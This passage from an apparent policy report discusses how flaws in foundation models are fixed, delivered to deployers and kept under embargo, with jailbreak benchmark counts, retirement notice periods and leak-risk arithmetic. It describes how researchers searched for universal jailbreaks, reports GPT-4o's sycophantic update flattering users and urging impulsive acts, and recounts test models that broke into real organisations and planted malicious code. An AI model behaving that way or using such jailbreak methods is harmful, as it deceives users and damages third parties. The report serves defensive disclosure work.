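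The main drawback of a filter is that it also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless tasks. But a wider safety margin frustrates more programmers. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. A deployer's product may therefore rely on a less capable model for some of its work.

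Filters also tend to work best against the attack that prompted them. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected published jailbreaks for a large test and rewrote most of them, because developers usually block the exact wording of a popular jailbreak while the method behind it still works. They recommend filters as one layer of defence among several.

### Going back to an earlier version

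A developer can also withdraw a faulty update and restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, which ChatGPT then used, because an update had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back overnight, and paying users were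 to follow later on Tuesday.

OpenAI needed about two days to remove the problem after recognising it. It had full control of the service and a suitable earlier version available. Users also lost whatever the update had improved, such as its use of fresher data.

The rollback worked because the sycophancy came with the update. A rollback would not fix a flaw that the earlier version shares, and older models are often easier to jailbreak. 0DIN, which makes a tool for testing models against known attacks, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. These counts come from one vendor, but they suggest that restoring an old model in response to a jailbreak could make attackers' work easier. But an older model may also have less knowledge of dangerous subjects,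 which is presumably why Anthropic is comfortable sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

### Training the flaw out

A developer usually has to train a model further to remove the cause of a flaw. For GPT-4o, OpenAI says it started with a model that had already learned from a very large body of text and trained it on examples of good responses. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, measures called reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users.

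OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. That interval is a rough guide to how long a fix might wait if it has to go out with the next regular update. It doesn't show how long a single fix takes, because work on several updates may have overlapped.

Further training can also introduce flaws, which is how the sycophancy arose. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released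 it anyway. A developer that cuts testing short to meet a disclosure deadline runs a similar risk of releasing a new flaw.

The rollback also gave OpenAI time for slower work. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company promised to change its core training techniques and system prompts and to have users do more testing before release.

Fixes for some flaws may have to wait for a new model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each current model an earliest retirement date, normally a year after its release. Those dates imply that Anthropic released four successors to Opus 4.6 during 2026, six to ten weeks apart. Fable 5 had a successor after 12 weeks and another ten weeks after that. Some of these successors may be the same underlying model with further training. At this pace, a developer that knows how to fix a flaw reported in spring could plausibly include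 the fix in a model it releases in summer.

Strong defences against jailbreaks have taken longer. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that US and British government researchers had found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's systems so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching it. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, beginning with the layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in mid-2025. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before release, but still had to add a classifier within weeks of releasing the model.

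### How much new versions fixed

A new version can remove a flaw in one area and leave it in others. Timm and colleagues, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested models from four developers in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. They split jailbreaks into 67 reusable parts. A program generated 1,000 random combinations of these parts, and one experienced tester chose another 500.

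The researchers used these combinations to ask for help with five kinds of harm: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per area and kept only those that worked at least half the time. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests per area, and any that passed again on the full set.

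| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test, but Grok 4.3, the previous Grok model, did. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. If a researcher had reported only the biological problem, SpaceXAI could have truthfully said that its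 new model fixed it, while deployers remained exposed to closely related attacks.

The comparison doesn't show why the biological jailbreaks stopped working, or how long any deliberate fix took. The figure of zero may also be too low. The researchers used automated judges to decide whether each attack had succeeded, and checked them against 600 answers labelled by people. The judges agreed with people on 89% of the answers and rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but in biology they missed about a third of the real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that truly worked on nine in ten requests would score only about 60%, below the 75% threshold. The same kind of judge found ten jailbreaks that met the threshold on Grok 4.3, so the improvement was probably real.

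The researchers also gave Grok 4.5 a higher limit on answer length than Grok 4.3, though the lower limit seemed to cut short fewer than 0.1% of answers. The costs in the table are for an attacker who already has the researchers' tools. The researchers didn't test models working as agents, and they judged whether answers were relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether they were correct.

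The results for Anthropic and OpenAI need the most caution because the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but can be especially effective against well-defended models. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's safety report, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, and expected more after OpenAI had mitigated them.

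Timm and colleagues argue that a developer that fails their test could do better by using defences that other companies have already publicly described and deployed. If so, a developer with weak safeguards has less excuse for a long embargo than one that has run out of known remedies. But it would still need to tune and test any defence it copied, and Anthropic and OpenAI have spent more than a year tuning and testing theirs.

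### Getting a fix to deployers

Many deployers' software sends requests to a model over the internet through the developer's application programming interface (API). The developer can put a new filter in front of the model without these customers having to do anything. A retrained model is harder to deliver because developers often release it under a new name and keep the old one running, so deployers can stay on the old release, known as a pinned version.

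Deployers pin a model version because they have tested their products on it, and pinning can protect them from new flaws. The dated versions of GPT-4o in OpenAI's API come from August and November 2024, so they predate the sycophantic update. But pinning also preserves old flaws. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API, where the dated versions will run until 14 January 2027, 11 months after ChatGPT users lost the model.

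A developer can move its API customers to a new model itself. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. This is a fast way to deliver a retrained model, but it can put a deployer's product on a model the deployer has never tested. The product may also stop working. For example, recent Claude models return an error if a request changes certain settings that could be changed in older models.

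Switching models can be quick. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and others on its Foundry platform, can move a customer with reserved capacity to a new model in 20 to 30 minutes. Most of the delay comes from testing. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. Developers and hosts therefore give notice before they retire a model. The table shows their minimum notice periods as of late 2026. The AWS periods come from its *Model lifecycle* and apply to models launched on Amazon's Bedrock platform since 7 September.

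| Provider | Ordinary notice | Faster retirement for safety or security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, and sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Possible if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | The notice policy has no stated exception |
| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models, 30 days for previews | Emergency retirement with shorter notice |
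| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | OpenAI's exceptions apply to GPT-6.1 Sol |

Notice periods for retiring models vary. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o in the API on 14 October 2026, giving customers three months' notice, half its current minimum for generally available models. Google gave 11 days' notice before shutting down a preview of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026.

OpenAI could have a corrected model ready on the day a researcher reports a flaw and still be serving the flawed model six months later if it follows its ordinary notice period. The safety exception allows it to move faster, but that would rush its customers. Retiring a model in an emergency without explanation during an embargo might also make outsiders suspicious, as the hurried change to Linux did before Spectre became public.

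### Hosts

Hosts add their own schedules and rules. Anthropic's retirement dates cover the platforms it operates, including some that customers reach through cloud companies, but not Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages for its cloud customers. AWS doesn't move Bedrock customers to a new model automatically, so if they don't switch, their requests fail after the retirement date.

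Providers can retire the same model at very different times. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and moved customers on its standard service to GPT-5.1, but OpenAI will keep serving that version until January 2027. Customers who have fine-tuned it can use their fine-tuned versions on Microsoft's platform until 1 October 2027, while OpenAI will retire fine-tuned versions on its own service along with the original. A developer's statement that it has retired a flawed model may therefore be true only of its own service.

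Microsoft keeps the parameters of a generally available model fixed, and its security patches to the surrounding software don't affect the model's outputs. Fixing a flaw in the model's behaviour therefore takes a new version or a measure outside the model. Microsoft upgrades its standard service region by region. Customers can refuse automatic upgrades, but their deployment then stops working when Microsoft retires the old model. Customers with reserved capacity always have to arrange the upgrade themselves.

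Hosts and developers have a large advantage over Apache, which had no list of the organisations that used Log4j. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using a retiring model, and Microsoft notifies the owners of active deployments. Anthropic also lets API customers download a record of which models they use, so a deployer can check in minutes whether it uses an affected model. These lists cover only direct customers, however. If a customer sells its product to a hospital, the hospital depends on that customer to pass on the warning. Anthropic tells customers of cloud platforms to check which retirement dates apply rather than rely on an email.

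### Open-weight copies and other derivatives

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but everyone who downloaded the old one decides whether to replace it, and some of them will be attackers who prefer the flawed copy. Filters on the developer's servers don't protect copies running elsewhere, so each deployer has to run its own filters. Timm and colleagues note that an attacker with an open-weight model can also interfere directly with how it runs, which a hosted service can prevent.

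In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems with prompts about 11 kinds of harm, first as written and then altered with known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and by about 21 percentage points on average among the three smaller systems. Three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the altered prompts, perhaps because they recognised the style of a jailbreak or failed to understand the request.

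The benchmark has too few systems to show that small models are generally weaker, and its automated judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. It also didn't test hosted models for comparison. But many of the attacks still worked after circulating among researchers and practitioners, so publishing an attack evidently doesn't ensure that downloadable models will resist it.

Companies that fine-tune a model on a developer's or host's platform can be equally stuck. They might want to repeat their training on a corrected model, but OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. AWS stops new fine-tuning on a model once it has announced the model's retirement. A company in this position may have to switch to an ordinary model and add its own instructions and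 filters, or rebuild its product on another platform. Either could easily take longer than the developer took to fix the original model.

### Comparison with Spectre and Log4j

Fixes for models, like those for Spectre, usually leave related attacks open, so Spectre is a closer precedent than Log4j for how well a model fix will work. Log4j is the closer precedent for getting a fix to every copy, at least where deployers run open-weight models. Testing a model fix differs from both cases because of the problems with statistics and reproducibility that Cattell and colleagues describe.

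| | Spectre | Log4j | Flaw in a foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the fix? | Chip makers wrote new microcode; makers of operating systems, browsers and programming tools changed their own software | Apache's volunteer maintainers | The developer retrains the model; developers, hosts and deployers can add filters; holders of open-weight copies must update or repair their own |
| Is the fix complete? | No. Researchers kept finding related attacks, and the underlying cause required new chips | Yes, but it took several releases | Seldom. It may stop a reported technique and leave variations or other kinds of harm |
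| Who has to act? | Cloud companies and everyone else who runs affected machines | Every organisation with the library somewhere in its software | Nobody downstream if the developer can fix its own service; otherwise hosts, deployers with pinned versions and holders of copies |
| Can anyone list the affected parties? | The main manufacturers and software makers, but not every owner of a machine | No. Apache had no list of users, and few organisations knew where they used the library | Developers and hosts can list direct customers, but not those customers' users or everyone with a downloaded copy |
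| How can one test the fix? | Run the known attacks on an updated machine and measure any slowdown | Check the installed version and try the attack | Make many attempts, including variations, and compare success rates before and after; keep the earlier results, because outsiders may lose access to the old version |

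## Choosing who is told before the public

Developers and hosts know who their direct customers are, so they could warn thousands of companies about a flaw before publishing it. But most of those companies can't do much until the developer has a mitigation ready, and any of them might leak the news. The parties to an embargo therefore have to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail.

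### The order of notice

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* bases the order of notification on what each party needs to do with the information. The organisation that writes the fix is told first because everyone downstream is waiting for it. Downstream vendors and deployers can be told later. For a foundation model, this reasoning gives roughly the following order.

| Party | When to tell it | What it needs |
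|---|---|---|
| Developer | Immediately | The full report, including the prompts, the model version and the route by which the reporter reached the model |
| Coordinator | With the developer, or once a second organisation has to act | The report, and a list of who already knows |
| Other developers with the same flaw | As soon as someone has good reason to think they have it | Enough of the method to reproduce the flaw on their own models |
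| Hosts | When there is a filter or corrected model to install, or earlier if they must build their own | The affected versions, the remedy, a test and the publication date |
| Deployers in high-stakes uses | When a mitigation works, shortly before publication | The worst likely outcome, the mitigation, a test and the publication date |
| Everyone else | On publication | The public advisory |

CERT/CC accepts that a vendor in direct contact with its downstream companies can often manage the response without a coordinator. This applies to a developer that serves its own model and has found the flaw only in that model. If a second developer has the same flaw, a neutral party can help, because the two are probably competitors.

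Other developers are told before hosts and deployers because some flaws are transferable, meaning they also work on other developers' models. If one developer publishes its fix first, attackers will try the same method on everyone else's models. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of people who handle security emergencies, warns about this for ordinary software in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), written with a US government agency.

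FIRST's examples show that a shared weakness can last for years when nobody tells the other makers. In 1999, one program for the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, included a protection against one kind of forgery. People discussed the protection on public mailing lists, but many competing programs lacked it until someone demonstrated a practical attack in 2008. Researchers also rediscovered a weakness in how web servers pass requests to other programs many times after 2001, without checking who else had it. After an attack appeared in 2016, the investigation led to 14 separate CVE entries. FIRST's reasons why vendors don't warn one another include not knowing that their peers use the same technology and wanting a competitive advantage.

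### What to tell deployers

Deployers need to know which model versions and access routes the flaw affects, the worst likely outcome, what to change, and when the public will be told. The exact prompt that defeats the model seldom helps them, and every copy of it could leak.

Testing is harder to arrange without revealing the attack method. If the remedy is a filter on the developer's servers, the deployer mostly needs to check whether the filter blocks legitimate work, which it can do with its own ordinary requests. To check that the filter stops the attack, the developer could attack the deployer's product and report only the result. That takes staff time, so developers could probably offer it to only a few high-stakes deployers.

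A deployer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model needs more information, because someone has to build its filter using examples of the attack. Companies that fine-tune models may also need examples if they want to train the flaw out. To act before publication, both groups need to know nearly as much as the developer, and the developer should accept the added risk of telling a company only if that company can build a repair.

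Even a notice that leaves out the attack method reveals some information. In the PHP case, Chainguard found one of the flaws within hours of hearing that something was coming. A similar hint about a model might reveal less, since people already assume that most models have some jailbreak. But a notice telling deployers to disable one particular tool would show an attacker where to look.

### How participants join an embargo

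CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case*, part of the Vultron protocol, recommends including all known vendors of the affected software. Coordinators may join too, as may deployers, outside experts and government agencies where there is a good reason. If "vendor" includes every company that sells a product built on a model, this rule could bring in thousands of participants, which would conflict with CERT/CC's principle that the group should be as small as the problem allows. For a model, it makes more sense to start with the companies that can change the model or put a filter in front of it.

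To add a newcomer, an existing participant proposes the current embargo and should withhold the report until the newcomer accepts. The newcomer can then propose changes like any other participant. CERT/CC recommends starting with a small group because it is easier to add people to an existing agreement than to negotiate a new one with everyone at once.

Companies can also state their terms in advance. CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes* recommends that vendors and coordinators include a default embargo period in their published disclosure policies. Suppose a cloud host's policy is to publish within seven days of learning about a flaw, and the existing embargo has three weeks left. The participants can ask the host to accept the longer period, shorten the embargo, leave the host out or wait two weeks before telling it. If a company wants more time than remains, CERT/CC advises telling it anyway,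 since some warning is better than none.

Some companies can't keep a flaw secret even if they agree to. Their security may be poor, or the law may require them to report flaws to a government that hasn't agreed to the embargo. CERT/CC recommends treating such companies like those with very short disclosure policies, which in the extreme case means they learn about the flaw when the public does. It also acknowledges that participants may disagree about which governments are adversaries. This could be a problem for foundation models, because global cloud companies operate under many governments.

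Telling too few organizations is also a risk, as when the Spectre embargo left out US-CERT and the smaller cloud providers. CERT/CC thinks telling only vendors is not enough when a flaw affects many industries or critical infrastructure, or when the best expertise is outside the vendors.

FIRST's guidelines put more emphasis on preparation. Vendors should know who is upstream and downstream of them and set up trusted channels, such as vetted mailing lists, before they need them. FIRST asks for "a reasonable embargo period" without giving a number of days, and suggests that groups that share sensitive information could expel members who leak it.

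A contract might deter leaks more strongly than an informal agreement. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that vendors in a supply chain consider binding agreements, but notes that getting everyone to sign is often not feasible. Developers of hosted models could do this more easily by adding confidentiality terms for security notices to their existing contracts with direct customers, though those terms would not bind the customers' own customers.

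### Each extra party raises the risk of a leak

Suppose that each party has the same probability q of leaking during the embargo, and that the parties act independently. The chance that one party keeps the secret is 1 − q, so the chance that all n parties keep it is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table is an illustration. Nobody has measured q, and both values are assumptions.

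| Parties told | Chance of a leak if q = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about Log4j and believes it missed some. If that many parties knew about a flaw during an embargo, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 81%.

The PHP embargo suggests that a q of 0.1% may be too low. At that rate, close to 100 vendors would have only about a 10% chance of any leak, yet the embargo failed in several ways in its last two days. One case can't establish a rate, and the failures weren't independent, since Chainguard released its builds early partly because so much was already public. Some companies are also much more likely to leak than others. The formula is still useful for comparing plans, because the risk grows with the number of parties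 whatever the exact value of q.

The formula also leaves out how long each party has to keep the secret. If each party instead has a 0.01% chance of leaking in any given week, a developer that tells 10 core parties and 500 deployers at the start of a 12-week embargo faces about a 46% chance of a leak. Waiting until the last week to tell the deployers lowers that to about 6%. The deployers still get a week to prepare, which is probably enough to switch off a tool or install a ready-made filter, but not to move a product to a new model.

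A leak late in the embargo also does less damage, because the developer is more likely to have a mitigation ready. This is another reason to tell deployers late, but late notice leaves users exposed when their deployer could have protected them weeks earlier. If a flaw lets outsiders take patients' records and a deployer can stop this by disconnecting one tool, waiting until the last week is hard to justify.

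FIRST describes an alternative for when too many companies need a warning. The vendor publicly announces that a fix is coming, names the product and the worst possible impact, and reveals nothing that would help an attacker exploit the flaw. The OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, did this on 28 April 2016, five days before it released fixes for several serious flaws. Everyone got the same time to find the staff and systems they would need. This approach suits flaws whose fixes have a definite release date. It would work less well if a developer had only a partial mitigation and didn't know when a lasting one would be ready.

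### The objection that large customers hear first

A company that gets early notice can protect its users before its competitors can, and may advertise the fact. Large customers are the most likely to get early notice because they have account managers and security teams that the developer already knows. Small companies, which have fewer people and probably need more time, find out on the day of publication. CERT/CC asks what criteria would justify telling one service provider and not another. Its stated aim is to give all affected vendors as much information as possible, as soon as possible.

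The usual argument against telling every deployer before the public is that the flaw would not stay secret, which would leave all of them worse off. It also matters how many people each notice protects. If a cloud host installs a filter for a model, the filter can protect every customer who uses the model through that host, including the small ones. This is a good reason to tell a large host before a small deployer.

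The first deployers to be told should be those where a failure would do the most harm and who could act on a warning. Size is a much weaker reason to tell a deployer first. A retailer with millions of customers may use a model only to write product descriptions, while a small charity may run a crisis line on the same model. The charity should hear first, because a failure there would do more harm and the charity could put a person back on the line.

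Developers could answer much of the objection by publishing their criteria in advance and letting any customer apply for early notice. They could ask applicants what their product is used for, what harm a failure might cause and whether someone is available to act at short notice. A short gap between private notice and publication would also limit the advantage of those told early. CERT/CC observes that if deciding who may know gets too complicated, a leak is certain and the parties might as well go public.

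### How AI flaws reach developers now

Few of these routes exist yet for AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while designing their FLARE-AI form, and found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report a flaw. Of the 12 existing reporting systems they surveyed, only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Eight, including programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report, but there is little sign that these three companies warn one another.

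Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to. Companies using the other forms could spend days planning an embargo on a flaw that is already on social media.

When a reporter names a model, the FLARE-AI software automatically adds its developer, the relevant coordinators and incident databases to the distribution list. The reporter can choose from dozens of organisations, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report by default. If CERT/CC receives the report, it can handle the case on VINCE, its web platform where a reporter and several vendors can join one discussion. CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* warns that separate conversations don't scale; 50 parties form 1,225 possible pairs.

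So far, FLARE-AI mainly covers the start of the chain from developer to deployers. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or dependence on another company's API to future work, and they haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending a report to several recipients at once could also cause a leak, because some incident databases exist to make problems public. A reporter with a dangerous jailbreak should therefore first select only the developer and CERT/CC, and add other recipients once the parties have agreed on an embargo.

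Outsiders may find it harder to reach companies further down the supply chain. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) sorted 264 AI companies by how they treat reports of AI flaws. Only 48 mentioned such flaws in their policies.

| Approach to AI flaws | Companies | Typical kind of company |
|---|---|---|
| States which AI issues it accepts | 46 | Model providers |
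| Doesn't address AI issues | 115 | Makers of generative AI applications |
| Turns away AI reports or has no channel | 103 | Data science services |

Among model providers, 8% had no channel for receiving disclosures from outsiders, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms. The sample came from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, so it probably leaves out many small deployers, which may be even harder to reach. A developer can email its own customers, but an outside researcher or coordinator who wants to warn them may have no address to use.

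### One supplier's fault and four announcements

In 2026 the security testing company Irregular had to tell several AI companies about the same problem, which came from a fault in its test environment rather than a flaw in a model. The case still shows what can happen when a shared supplier notifies everyone but the recipients publish separately.

Irregular was running simulated exercises in which AI models tried to break into fictional companies. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. According to OpenAI (2026), one fictional target had the same name as a real website, which an OpenAI model then broke into. Anthropic's models compromised three organisations. In one of those incidents, a model uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and the code ran on 15 real systems.

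Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and later said that it had told all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic had gone public by 31 July, when *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported Anthropic's three breaches. OpenAI published its account on 4 August. The next day, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company (*Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, Claims Journal, 2026).

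*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google confirmed only on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The confirmation came after The Wall Street Journal had broken the story, and seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Google had thought the incidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

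Google had reasonable grounds for its view. The company had contacted the organisations its model broke into, and Irregular said it had repaired the environment weeks earlier. Google's users had nothing to install or switch off. But three other developers had already described the problem publicly, so Google's silence didn't keep a useful secret from attackers, and it made it harder for others to judge how widespread the problem was.

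On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether the fault affected other clients. Irregular later said it had already notified those clients by then. It may have owed them confidentiality, but in July it could have asked them all to agree on one publication date, or at least to let it state how many companies were involved.

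Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the incidents were largely a single failure to manage a supplier. For months, many people had treated them as separate cases of AI models breaking out of control. Constantin seems right about the shared cause, although the models did real damage once online. OpenAI has promised to work out clearer rules with its testing partners for notifying one another of incidents, and those rules could include a joint announcement date when one supplier's fault affects several developers.

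## Setting the length of the embargo

The parties to an embargo often start from the standard period in a published policy. In November 2026, two prominent finders of software bugs shortened their standard periods within three days of each other.

Since 2021, Google's Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to fix a bug and users another 30 days to install the fix before publishing the details. On 13 November, Silvanovich announced that the team was dropping the extra 30 days. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team now publishes 90 days after it reports a bug, regardless of when or whether the vendor fixes it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. If attackers are already using the bug, the limit is seven days.

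Project Zero may still delay publication when publishing is likely to cause very widespread harm that a delay would help prevent. It has done so five times in 12 years. Project Zero's disclosure FAQ (2019, last updated in July 2025) lists ten extended reports out of 2,103. Spectre and Meltdown got 216 days, flaws in the Exynos modems that some phones use got 136 or 174, and a 2016 flaw got 145. The other four were bugs that attackers were already using, for which the team extended a seven-day limit to between 23 and 101 days.

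Anthropic, which uses its models to look for bugs in other people's software, is also moving away from 90 days. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced on 16 November that high- and critical-severity bugs will get 30 days and all others 45, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. If a fix requires changing a technical specification, or if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, the company will negotiate a date with the vendor. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows 14 more days for a vendor that asks for them and is making progress.

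Both policies cover bugs that these organisations report to others. They don't commit Google or Anthropic to any deadline for flaws that outsiders report in Gemini or Claude.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has written one of the few policies that cover flaws in models. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, Transluce generally publishes security flaws in public AI systems within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort. A security flaw must be clearly undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help, and have a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify. Transluce treats most other problems, including sycophancy, deception and manipulation, as behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice.

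| Organisation | What it reports | Usual time to publication | What can change the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Bugs in other organisations' products, and in Google's | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | Active attacks (7 days), earlier publication by someone else, a vendor's request to publish sooner, or a rare exception |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Bugs it finds in other people's software | 30 days for serious bugs, 45 for others | Active attacks (7 days), a 14-day extension, or a negotiated date for unusually difficult fixes |
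| OpenAI | Bugs it finds in other people's software | No fixed period | The vendor's consent, active attacks, or a vendor that doesn't respond or act |
| Transluce | Security flaws in AI systems | Up to about 60 days | Agreement with a developer that is working on a fix |
| Transluce | Behavioural flaws in AI systems | Case by case | Whether a fix exists, and whether secrecy would help the public |

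The OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), in which the company declines to commit to strict timelines.

### What developers promise people who report model flaws

People who report flaws to AI developers get much vaguer terms. In its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) asks anyone who reports a security bug in its products to keep it confidential while the company works on a fix. Once it has a solution or a good enough mitigation, it will agree on a publication date with the reporter. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour, which OpenAI wants people to report through separate channels. In 2024 OpenAI told bug bounty participants that it aimed to authorise publication within 90 days, but it excluded model safety issues from that programme too, saying they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

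In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems. It pays for attacks that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time, but not for jailbreaks, which go to private programmes. In July OpenAI made its biology jailbreak programme permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants sign an NDA, which in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered every prompt, finding and communication.

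Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, does not cover adversarial testing of its models but gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them not to reveal even that one exists until they have the company's written confirmation. It sets no deadline for that confirmation. It leaves researchers free to report similar flaws to other companies, which matters for flaws that transfer between models.

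From January, Anthropic will expect a volunteer who maintains free software to deal with a serious bug within 30 days, while setting no limit for itself. This is partly defensible because customers don't have to do anything when Anthropic fixes a bug on its own servers, so they lose little by hearing about it late. But that reasoning doesn't apply to a model flaw that a deployer could guard against by disconnecting a tool or adding a filter.

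A reporter who hasn't signed an NDA can name a publication date in the first message, and Anthropic asks reporters to mention any plans to publish. But the company's promise not to take legal action covers only people who follow its rules, so publishing without confirmation carries some legal risk. Transluce puts pressure on developers, because it may give no notice to those that offer researchers no such promise or have a record of retaliating against them.

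### How long researchers have kept model flaws secret

In the best-known embargo on a model flaw, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 that ChatGPT could be made to leak its training data, and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November. They pointed out that OpenAI could block the unusual request that caused the leak without solving the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised the data. The embargo was long enough for a mitigation, but its length was unrelated to how long it would take to fix the memorisation itself.

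In March 2024 Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which showed how to recover the last layer of some OpenAI models through the ordinary API. They had warned the affected services first, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Nobody had to retrain a model, because the leak came from how much detail the API returned. A flaw in a model service can be fixed quickly and fairly completely when its cause is outside the model.

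CERT/CC gave most of the companies in its 2025 jailbreak case 50 days and X only 17. Other researchers have promised 90-day embargoes but never had to apply them. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 jailbreak prompts from online communities such as Discord and Reddit and scored the risk of each from 0 to 100. Its stated policy was to report flaws scoring 80 or more to the developers within 48 hours and keep them private for 90 days, but no prompt scored above 47. An embargo would have been pointless anyway, because the prompts came from public forums.

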